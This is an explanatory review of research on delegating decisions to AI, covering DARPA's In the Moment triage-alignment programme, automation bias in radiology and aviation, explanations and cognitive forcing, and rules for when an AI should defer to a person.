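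People were most willing to delegate the decisions they found hardest. In the second experiment, 17% of participants who found the choice very easy delegated it, compared with 41% of those who found it very difficult. When a hard decision has no agreed right answer, the outcome can't show whether the AI deserved people's confidence, so they could go on overestimating the AI indefinitely.

People may want to hand a decision to an AI when those affected would prefer a human to make it. Hüholt and Szech cite a 2024 study by Freisinger and Schneider of a hypothetical decision about layoffs, in which people deciding on their own behalf were keener to delegate to an AI than those acting for someone else. In interviews, the main reason people gave for delegating was relief from the burden of responsibility. Participants in the position of the employees preferred a human decision-maker when managers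 were deciding on their own behalf. Whether delegating relieves a manager of legal responsibility depends on who had the authority to decide.

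## Whom do people trust with a decision that has no agreed right answer?

People tend to trust a decision-maker who makes the choices they would have made. Most of the evidence comes from a US military research programme, in which medics usually preferred an AI that shared their priorities to one that didn't. But shared priorities raised trust only slightly, and a medic who prefers one AI to another may still not want either to decide who gets treated first.

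### Why accuracy is no guide

Suppose a medic reaches an injured attacker and a less seriously wounded victim, and can treat only one at a time. One experienced medic would start with the attacker, who is closer to death. Another would start with the victim, because the attacker is to blame for the injuries. As with the two surgeons after the bus crash, there is no agreed right answer, so an AI's good record of estimating blood loss doesn't show whether it puts the right patient first.

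The US military's research agency, DARPA, launched a programme called In the Moment in 2022 to study the delegation of decisions that have no agreed right answer. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) traces the approach to medical imaging. Radiologists often draw different outlines around the same organ, so researchers check whether a program's outline falls within the spread of the experts' outlines. In the Moment similarly compares an AI's decisions with those of trusted people, then tests whether people will delegate to an AI that decides as they do. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust for the programme as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision. The programme's experiments also measured trust as an attitude, by asking for ratings.

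### Measuring a medic and steering the AI

The programme describes each medic by a few attributes. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, used four:

| Attribute | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | How far the medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened |
| Affiliation focus | How far the medic favours patients with ties to the medic's own unit |
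| Personal safety | How far the medic puts their own safety first when triage is dangerous |
| Search or stay | How far the medic looks for more casualties instead of treating the current ones |

Medics reveal their attributes by answering short scenarios that each force a trade-off. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* that an accurate profile would take 30 to 50 questions per scenario. That was too many to ask, so they used far fewer and turned each medic's answers into a smooth probability distribution. A distribution also captures inconsistency, since a medic who usually tries to save the most lives won't do so every time.

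Researchers have also made language models decide according to a chosen profile. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) presents 62 triage scenarios built around six attributes, including fairness and risk aversion. The researchers described an attribute to the model and told it to decide like someone high or low on it. They sampled five answers under each instruction, and each answer given under the opposite instruction counted against the option it chose. Without this steering, the best model, Llama 2 13B, matched the target about half the time, as expected if it gave the same answer whatever the target. With steering, it matched 83.0% of high targets and 86.4% of low ones. That model is now long out of date, but the later systems build on the same idea.

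Steering a model towards a particular value can reverse its decision. In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) gave a model a case in which a car had injured a thief and a person who had tried to stop him. The thief's injuries were worse, and the unsteered model selected him for treatment first. When the researchers set the model to favour moral merit, it selected the other person first.

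In a newer method, the model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and simple arithmetic then selects the option closest to the medic's profile, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, the company that built the method. If a medic scores 0.8 out of 1 on merit focus, and the model rates treating the victim first at 0.9 and treating the attacker first at 0.1, the system chooses the victim because 0.9 is closer to 0.8. The ratings make the choice easier to inspect than when the model simply names a patient. To test such methods, researchers need scenarios with every possible response labelled for its attributes. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) calls this a steerable benchmark.

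Finally, an alignment score measures how closely the AI's decisions resemble the medic's. Cohn and colleagues based theirs on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions P and Q:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. In a simplified case with two options, suppose a medic treats the victim first 80% of the time. An AI that does so 60% of the time has a divergence of about 0.03 from the medic, and an AI that does so 20% of the time has a divergence of about 0.28.

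### How much similarity raises trust

The programme's early results were mixed. Cohn and colleagues first tested 32 military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics, who judged the decisions of unnamed decision-makers without knowing whether they were human. Alignment did not significantly predict trust. In a later study with revised scenarios, alignment predicted trust for one attribute, the priority on saving the most lives, but not reliably for the other, the priority on patients' later quality of life. The researchers then rescored the same answers against those of a larger population and found that alignment predicted trust for both attributes. The new scoring may well be better, but changing a measure after a disappointing result makes a false positive more likely, so the quality-of-life finding needs to be tested in a new study.

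McVay and colleagues ran a stronger test with 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and reported results for 64. They measured each participant's attributes, then showed the participant decisions by three kinds of AI: one that followed the available profile closest to the participant's, one that followed the least similar profile, and an unsteered baseline. Participants rated their trust in each AI and chose which of two they would delegate to.

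Alignment predicted trust only weakly. The correlation was 0.22 when the AI followed a single attribute and 0.23 when it followed several, so alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. Participants' choices look much more decisive. They picked the aligned AI over the baseline 85% of the time, and each extra unit of alignment multiplied the odds of that choice by 2.75.

These results are compatible because a forced choice doesn't record how strong a preference is. A medic who would rate one AI 3.6 out of 5 and the other 3.4 makes the same choice as one who would rate them 5 and 1. The 85% also depends on the baseline, which would have been chosen more often if it had shared more of the medics' priorities. The 256 choices came from only 64 people.

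Civilians responded similarly. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), 263 people without medical training made triage decisions, then saw a decision-maker face similar cases and make either the same choice as they had or the opposite one. Matching the participant's choice multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. The correlation between agreement and trust was 0.22 among participants from a paid online panel and 0.15 among those from Reddit.

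Smith and colleagues also varied whether participants could read the reasons for each decision. Having no explanations, rather than explanations available behind a button, lowered the odds of a higher rating by 36% among participants who disagreed with the decision and by only about 10% among those who agreed. These estimates contradict their conclusion that explanations help most when people already agree with the AI. However, neither the 36% drop nor the difference between the two groups was statistically significant, so the effect of explanations remains unclear.

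The programme's researchers have published two other tests, both in 2025: *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI*, by Summerville, Marti and colleagues, and an October journal paper, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, whose title gives its conclusion. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, summarise Summerville's 2025 work as showing that both online participants and military triage experts were more willing to trust and delegate to AIs they perceived as deciding the way they would. Perceived similarity is weaker evidence than a measured score, because someone who already trusts a decision-maker may assume it thinks as they do.

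### Virtual reality and the UK trials

Medics who answer a written scenario one way may act differently with casualties in front of them. McVay and colleagues therefore had people triage casualties in virtual reality, where they could move around and decide more freely. The attributes from the written scenarios predicted the order in which they treated patients, whom they evacuated and how they responded to a threat. This supports the claim that the attributes describe how medics behave, but the study did not test their willingness to delegate.

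Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials with the programme's tools in October 2025, at barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, researchers first measured participants' attributes in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. Participants reviewed the decisions of a "medic" and said whether they would delegate to it. The medic was an AI set to resemble the participant or differ from them, and the researchers revealed this only after the exercise. In April 2026, UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reported that Dstl was still analysing the results.

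Hiding that the decision-maker is an AI keeps participants' general opinion of machines from affecting their answers, so researchers can tell how much similarity matters. But a medic in the field will know it is an AI, and in Myers and Everett's experiments, people trusted moral advice less when they thought it came from an AI. The blinded trials can therefore show whether similarity makes people more likely to delegate, but not how much of that effect would remain once medics knew they were delegating to an AI.

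### From triage to cyber defence

The programme's second phase began in April 2025 and extends the work to computer security, where defenders also have to choose between conflicting goals. Rebuilding a hacked server may stop a leak, but it takes the server offline for its users. One operator may put confidentiality first, another data integrity, and another availability.

Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, started with an agent that had learned to defend a simulated network by trial and error. They adjusted its choices to an operator's priorities without retraining it:

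probability of an action = (1 − α) × the trained agent's probability + α × the probability that the operator's priorities imply

Suppose the trained agent would rebuild a database server 10% of the time, while an operator's concern for confidentiality implies 70%. If α, the weight on the operator's preferences, is 0.5, the agent rebuilds the server 40% of the time. Raising α makes the agent follow the operator more closely but can weaken the defence of the rest of the network. The researchers therefore built another version that switches between the two sets of probabilities as an attack develops. It matched the operator's preferences better and largely preserved the agent's performance. The method worked on simulated networks of 16 to 61 machines.

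These experiments had no human participants, so they can't show whether security staff would trust such an agent. Unlike the triage experiments, they do measure how much performance is lost when an AI follows a person's priorities. This is possible because the simulation has its own score, with penalties for compromised machines.

### Would medics give up the decision?

McVay and colleagues' 85% figure comes from choices between two AIs, so a medic who would rather decide for herself still has to pick one. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) distinguishes a choice, such as which path to take, from the decision about how to make that choice. People can delegate it, but they can also follow a rule, stick to a routine or proceed in small steps. A medic torn between two patients might prefer a written protocol to any AI, even one with priorities similar to hers, and a forced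 choice between AIs would not reveal this.

Kitware has described the second phase's target in two ways that blur the difference between preferring an AI and delegating to it. In *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the target is to raise the preference for aligned AI over a baseline from 60% to 85%. In Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), the same percentages refer to the share of human decisions that people delegate to AI. McVay and colleagues' result reaches the first target but is not evidence about the second, because a medic could prefer the aligned AI every time and never delegate a decision to it. DARPA's original plan included an unlabelled human professional among the decision-makers, which would at least show whether medics prefer a similar AI to a colleague. To measure delegation, researchers would also have to let participants keep the decision for themselves.

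Even a medic who is willing to delegate may be wrong to do so. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person weighs an AI's values against the accuracy of its beliefs and the range of actions open to it. Suppose an AI has the same goal as a medic, to save the most lives, but often underestimates internal bleeding. Patients will die as a result, and the medic might do better with a more accurate AI whose priorities differ slightly from hers. Trusting an AI with every possible problem would require almost perfect agreement on values and complete trust in its beliefs.

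The programme partly addresses this objection, since Turek lists expertise among the human characteristics that could go into an AI and presents the alignment score as a way to establish appropriate trust. DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024) describes the goal as AI that people are willing to trust and would not be foolish to trust. But a trust rating can't show whether the trust is foolish. A better test would be to give medics several AIs with the same priorities but different levels of medical skill, and see whether they delegate to the more skilled ones.

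An AI can also copy a medic's choices without sharing her reasons, so it may choose differently in an unfamiliar case. Keswani and colleagues argue that people want AI to reason as they do, and surveyed 150 Americans about three imaginary systems of equal accuracy. In 5 of 16 areas, including medical allocation, bail and military targeting, a clear majority preferred the system with humanlike reasoning. However, the survey described this as the reasoning of "a thoughtful, informed person", who might reason differently from the respondent. In a separate question about kidney allocation and self-driving cars, more than a quarter said it was essential that the AI decide as they would with enough time and information. A profile of a medic's actual choices may not match what she would decide under those conditions, since it may include choices she made in haste or by mistake.

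Some preferences should not guide treatment. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons may decide the order in which wounded soldiers receive care, so a badly wounded enemy comes before a lightly wounded comrade, whatever a medic with a high affiliation focus would prefer. The same principle would put the attacker in the opening example first, so experts' disagreement doesn't prove that a case has no right answer. Steering does not rule out such preferences, because Hu and colleagues' targets included low fairness as well as high fairness.

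DARPA assigned one of the programme's four technical areas to legal, moral and ethical expertise. Measuring a preference does not mean approving it. Dstl's example of affiliation focus assumes that the patients have comparable injuries, so medical urgency cannot settle the order of treatment. This suggests that a sensible limit for a working system would be to use a medic's profile only to choose between options that medical rules already permit.

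No one in these studies delegated a decision about a real patient. Real danger and responsibility might make medics less willing to delegate, or more willing. In Hüholt and Szech's donation experiments, real stakes made people more willing to delegate to an AI. Virtual reality makes the scene more realistic, but participants still aren't responsible for anyone's death. Smith and colleagues call for field experiments in military exercises and emergency drills, and for longer studies that track people's trust after the AI has made mistakes.

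### AI that speaks for a patient

Similarity is a more defensible goal when the AI decides on behalf of the person it resembles. In advance care planning, people say what treatment they would want if they became too ill to decide. A relative often has to speak for them later, and *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which such proxies misrepresented patients' wishes in about a third of cases. An AI does this job correctly if it decides as the patient would, even if a doctor or relative would choose differently.

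Sim and colleagues built a prototype proxy on GPT-4o and tested it with 15 people aged 40 or over. Participants entered what mattered to them, such as independence or avoiding pain. They then decided whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped in each of five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. After each decision, they saw the AI's recommendation and its reasons, and could correct it for the next round.

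Participants said they agreed with the AI in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%), but in nine of those they had chosen the opposite before seeing its recommendation. The AI matched their independent choices in only 56 cases (75%). A fixed rule that ignored everyone's values, resuscitating in the first two scenarios and not in the last three, would have matched 53 choices (71%), by a count from the published decisions. That rule benefits from hindsight, but the small difference suggests that the AI's matches depended more on the scenarios than on information about each person. The 75% figure also doesn't show that the AI would do better than a relative, because the figure for human proxies comes from other patients and other decisions.

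The nine changes of mind are hard to interpret, because the AI's reasons may have helped participants work out what they wanted or simply persuaded them. Helping people work out what they want would be useful while they can still discuss the decision, but persuading them would be dangerous in a system that is supposed to represent them.

Participants imagined that the AI could draw out their values, teach them about the choices ahead, defend their wishes in a family dispute, or make decisions that a human would have to approve. Sim and colleagues favour an advocate that learns a person's preferences over the years and speaks for them in discussions about their care. It would need to update its record of those preferences regularly, because nine of the 15 participants changed at least one stated preference within a single session.

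## Why do people follow wrong advice, and what reduces it?

People follow wrong advice when checking it seems to take more effort than it is worth, or when they see nothing to show that it is wrong. They do so less often when errors are easier to spot. Remedies that only make people warier often lead them to reject correct advice too, which can make the team less accurate.

Automation bias is only one cause of over-reliance. A radiologist who accepts a program's incorrect report of a wrist fracture without examining the image shows automation bias. A colleague who examines the image carefully and still accepts the report because she can't tell it is wrong has also over-relied, but telling her to check more carefully won't help.

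### Missed events and false alarms

In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied automation bias with flight simulators. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, distinguishes two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated aid didn't report it. A commission error is following a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite contradictory information. A radiologist makes an omission error if she misses a fracture because the program didn't mark it, and a commission error if she reports a fracture in a healthy wrist because the program marked one there.

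In one experiment, 80 students steered a simulated aircraft while watching a map and four gauges. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid sometimes failed and that the map and gauges were always right. Of the 100 events that required a response, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions on average. Yet they did better overall, giving 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for students without it. The aid prevented more errors than it caused, so overall accuracy alone would not have revealed the errors it caused.

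The students thought that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so too much faith in the aid doesn't explain these errors. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

Adding a second person did not help either. In a follow-up with 144 students, pairs made about as many errors as people working alone. The students acting as co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to solve, which may have distracted them, but real co-pilots have other duties too.

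### How wrong advice takes hold

Advice can act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. The legal testimony experiments described earlier are fairly direct evidence of this, because people judged a case better before they saw an AI's wrong assessment than after.

Radiologists also follow wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to Sánchez, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

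Wrong advice may not explain all of that drop, because correct suggestions may have raised the first figure in each pair. Experience seems to help readers resist wrong suggestions, though even the experts were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The evidence on other influences is less consistent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that earlier findings conflict on whether time pressure makes the bias worse.

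Effort also affects whether people follow wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Checking less can be a reasonable way to save effort if the system is nearly always right and its mistakes do little harm, but not when reading a scan for cancer.

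People may also look less carefully at cases the system has marked as normal. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that they looked at these cases less often and for less time. Missing these cancers is an omission error, like the students' failure to notice unannounced events.

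### A heart-sound program that stopped working

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, tested whether doctors notice when an AI fails. Neely (2026) summarises the experiment in *A human in the loop is not a control*. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help while the researchers lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. In the last block, the researchers also mismatched the audio and visual cues, a further sign that something was wrong.

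The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly.

With the AI at 0% accuracy, every correct answer contradicted it, so the physicians must have overruled it in at least 58% of the cases in the last block. Yet most of them did not report that it had deteriorated. Someone who judges one case at a time can repeatedly disagree with a program without concluding that it is broken. A hospital that logs every disagreement could notice much sooner. The researchers recommend monitoring by organisations, which can see patterns across thousands of decisions.

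The 23-point drop overstates the harm from wrong advice, because the physicians also lost the good advice they had at the start. The mismatched cues may also have made the last block harder. The experiment tested a single skill, and 38% of the participants were still in training. The AI also failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice, which makes the drop in accuracy unusually large but should also have made the failure easier to notice. A program that slowly got worse might go unnoticed for longer.

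### A wrong label that seems to confirm itself

In the heart-sound experiment, physicians had to recognise the AI's errors from the cases themselves. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave 223 physicians another source of evidence, the results of their own treatment decisions. Each physician decided whether to give an experimental drug to each of 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

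In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

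| | "High sensitivity" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients |
|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians' own treatment choices made the labels look partly correct. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the others. At the true recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would get better. The first group would do better only because more of its members received the drug. To discover that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare recovery rates among treated patients alone, which were the same in both groups.

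Each physician also saw weaker evidence than these averages suggest. With groups of 27 and 17 treated patients, recovery rates would differ by more than 14 percentage points by chance about a third of the time. A physician who assumed that someone had already validated the AI could reasonably still trust its labels to some extent. Vinas and colleagues accept that the physicians may have been sensibly deferring to the AI on an unfamiliar disease.

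The ratings of the useless drug are harder to defend, since about 18 of the 25 patients whom the average physician left untreated would have recovered anyway. But people tend to overrate a treatment when most patients get better without it, so physicians would probably have rated the drug above zero even without any labels. The gap of about 20 points between the two groups is therefore better evidence of the AI's influence than the ratings themselves.

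Studies that give people outcome feedback have tended to show more synergy, but these physicians got feedback after every patient and still believed the labels. The feedback told them whether the patient had recovered, which is less useful than learning whether the AI was right. Their opinions of AI did not significantly predict how they treated the patients. The physicians joined through an online survey platform and reported their own profession. They also had no medical histories to consult, so doctors in real clinics may have more reason for doubt.

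### Explaining the advice

If an AI gives its reasons, people might reject its answer when those reasons are bad. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues tested this by asking participants to classify beer and book reviews as positive or negative. The AI was right 84% of the time. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and 88% when the display also highlighted the words behind the AI's answer.

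Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting evidence for both answers whenever the AI was less confident. People then agreed with the AI less often on those reviews. But doubting an answer helps only if people can find a better one, and their overall accuracy didn't improve.

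Explanations did reduce overreliance in some of the maze experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022). Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and the AI's suggestion was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

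The drawn path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Checking whether a line crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a maze that size. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information but didn't help, because tracing them was hard work too. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and people almost stopped accepting wrong answers. However, only 15 people saw that version, and the color change made the error hard to miss.

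*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) concludes that an explanation is useful only as far as it lets a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification. This fits both sets of results. A line through a wall proves that a path through a maze is wrong, but highlighting the word "delicious" in a beer review doesn't settle whether the reviewer liked the beer.

A box around a suspected wrist fracture helps with only some of the program's errors. It shows the radiologist where to look, so she can check a false alarm more easily. If the program misses a fracture, there is no box, and she still has to search the whole image. Explanations of this kind are therefore better suited to preventing commission errors than omission errors.

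### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also make people think before they accept an AI's answer, a technique researchers call cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some participants had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Participants had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a photograph of a meal and choose a substitute. The AI named the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

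| Share who found the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing cut the share of wrong AI advice that people followed from 64% to 48%. On the questions where the AI was wrong, people with forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI. Forcing barely changed overall accuracy, which implies that it lowered accuracy where the AI was right. Based on the published averages, that drop was roughly five points, from 72% to 67%.

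In the heart-sound experiment, one group of physicians formed their own view before they saw the AI's answer. Neely reports that this did not improve their performance. In the final block, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. The experiment had only 48 physicians, so the gap is weak evidence that requiring them to form a view first does harm, but the result is a good reason not to rely on that requirement as a safeguard.

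The tasks may explain some of the difference. People without AI found the right ingredient in about half of the questions the AI got wrong, which means many participants had useful knowledge that forcing could bring out. Forcing a physician to commit to an answer is less useful if she can't identify the heart sound. Motivation may matter too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on psychiatric assessments of violence risk. They failed especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

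### When more caution lowers accuracy

A remedy should be judged by its effect on both kinds of reliance error, accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice. Suppose a warning raises the share of a program's wrong answers that a radiologist rejects from 30% to 60%, but also raises the share of its right answers that she rejects from 5% to 15%. The table shows how many of 1,000 cases she diagnoses correctly. Each case has two possible answers, so her correct diagnoses are the right answers she accepts plus the wrong ones she rejects.

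| | Program right in 600 cases | Program right in 900 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 570 + 120 = 690 | 855 + 30 = 885 |
| After the warning | 510 + 240 = 750 | 765 + 60 = 825 |

The warning has the same effect on her behaviour in both columns, but it adds 60 correct diagnoses with the weaker program and removes 60 with the better one. With the better program, she catches 30 more errors but changes 90 more right answers to wrong ones, so the warning is worthwhile only if the errors she catches are at least three times as harmful as the ones she adds.

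Researchers often include many wrong AI answers in their experiments so that they have enough errors to study. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions in Buçinca and colleagues' study and on 30% of the later mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' study. A remedy that raises accuracy in such an experiment could lower it in a hospital where the AI is wrong less often.

Some people would do better by following advice more often. When the knee radiologists described earlier had started out wrong, they adopted only 16% of the right advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, but they were only 49.8% accurate with its predictions. With explanations, they were 48.8% accurate but more confident. When the AI disagreed with them, each extra point of initial confidence lowered their odds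 of adopting its answer by about 42%. Judging by the published statistics, only about 27 people took part, so the exact figures are uncertain. But if the AI was about as accurate on these cases as on earlier ones, the participants would have done far better by following it every time.

### Stating the AI's uncertainty

A confidence figure could avoid this trade-off by showing people which answers to doubt. The figure has to be accurate, so that answers given with 85% confidence are right about 85% of the time. People also have to do better than the AI on the cases where its confidence is low. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which decisions didn't improve because people struggled with the same cases as the AI.

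The same paper cites Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that an AI's stated confidence changed what people believed about its answers, but that the accuracy people had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted those answers. Hedged wording such as "it may be" made people less likely to accept the AI's answers but did not make people more accurate.

Bo and colleagues compared several warnings in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). Four hundred people answered law-school admission questions or estimated quantities, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. By design, good and bad advice were equally common. One group saw a fixed reminder to verify the information, another saw highlights on words the model had given a low probability, and a third saw reasoning with the final answer removed.

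On the law questions, withholding the answer and highlighting both made people reject more wrong advice, but people also seemed to reject more right advice. Only the plain reminder significantly improved the balance between the two there, and none of the three did so on the estimation task. None significantly changed accuracy on either task. Each participant saw the reminder only a couple of times, and a fixed reminder may lose its effect with repetition.

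It is probably still worth showing the AI's confidence as a number, since participants who saw it in Bansal and colleagues' study did better than both the AI alone and unaided people. But no participants in that comparison saw the AI's answers without the confidence figures, so the gain may have come from the answers alone.

### Training and planted errors

One kind of training warns people in general terms that they tend to over-rely on automated aids. In Skitka's follow-up experiment, students who learned about omission and commission errors, and how to prevent them, followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the usual training. Ordering students to verify every instruction did not reliably help, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one.

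None of this reduced omission errors, probably because people can check a wrong instruction but get no cue when the program fails to announce an event. A radiologist can double-check every fracture the program marks, but to catch the ones it misses, she has to search every image as if she had no program.

Warnings also reduced how much of an AI's bias non-experts acquired in a simulated medical task, according to experiments reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. The researchers found no evidence that it mattered whether the AI's errors were false alarms or misses. It might matter in a hospital, because doctors know that the two have different consequences, whereas the participants had little reason to treat them differently.

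Specific training teaches people where a particular system fails. If a radiologist knows that the wrist program often mistakes a child's growth plate for a fracture, she can examine those images more closely and accept its other answers as readily as before. In principle, this avoids the drawback of general caution, which can lead people to reject correct advice too. But someone must find the weakness first, and the training won't prepare her for a new kind of failure. The experiments with general warnings don't show how well specific training works.

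Practice with planted errors might keep people attentive and teach them what the errors look like. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, an article on treating life-threatening infections, recommends simulations in which the AI gives deliberately wrong advice. It also cites a randomised study in which a biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy and explanations did not fully restore it. The mechanism is plausible, but the proposal still needs a trial that compares clinicians who practise with planted errors with others who practise without them.

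Neely suggests that organisations plant known errors in the work people review and measure how many the reviewers catch. If a hospital's program is wrong in 5% of cases, it makes about 100 errors in 2,000 images, and the hospital may never find out about many of them. The hospital would know the right answer to each of 100 planted errors. If a radiologist catches 60, her true catch rate on errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%. The hospital would have to remove every planted error before it could affect a patient. It should also count how often she rejects correct advice, because frequent planted errors could teach her that the program is less reliable than it is.

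## Which cases should the AI decide, and which the person?

The AI should decide the cases it is likelier to get right, and the person should decide the rest, with some allowance for how much of the person's time they take. A hospital that works this way lets the program report some wrist images alone and sends the others to a radiologist, rather than asking her to weigh the program's advice on every image. This gives her fewer chances to rely on the program too much or too little, but the hospital needs a way to tell, before anyone knows the diagnosis, who should read which image.

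### The rule and a worked example

The AI should decide a case if:

AI's expected loss < person's expected loss + cost of the person's time

Expected loss is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it does. Suppose a wrong diagnosis does 100 units of harm, and on a certain kind of image the program is wrong 30% of the time and the radiologist 19%. The program's expected loss is 30 and hers is 19. If her time is valued at 5 units per image, her total is 24 and she should read it. If she is the only radiologist on a busy night and her time is valued at 15 units, her total is 34, and the program should decide even though it is less accurate.

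The next example leaves out the cost of time and counts all errors as equally harmful.

| Images | Share of all images | Program right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 95% | 86% |
| Unusual | 20% | 70% | 81% |
| All | 100% | 90.0% | 85.0% |

If the program reads every routine image and the radiologist reads every unusual one, together they get 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 81% = 92.2% right. This counts as synergy even though the two never work on the same image.

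Sorting mistakes quickly erase the gain from dividing images between the radiologist and the program. A routine image is 9 percentage points less likely to be diagnosed correctly if it goes to the radiologist, and an unusual one is 11 points less likely if it goes to the program. If a fifth of each kind goes to the wrong reader, accuracy falls to 90.3%, and at about 23% it is no better than if the program read every image.

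Most of this loss comes from routine images, because there are four times as many of them. A more cautious sorting rule might find only half of the unusual images but misdirect just 5% of the routine ones. Accuracy would then be 90.7%, and the radiologist would read 14% of all images, instead of the 32% she reads when a fifth are misdirected.

### How a system learns when to defer

Under a deferral rule, the AI passes some cases to a person instead of deciding them. The simplest rule sends the person every case where the AI's confidence is below a threshold. It doesn't account for whether the person can judge the case any better, so it would send a radiologist a blurred image that she can't read either.

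In 2018 David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed "learning to defer", which trains the AI to take account of the person as well. The AI is penalized for its own errors on cases it decides and for the person's errors on cases it passes on. It also incurs a penalty each time it passes a case on.

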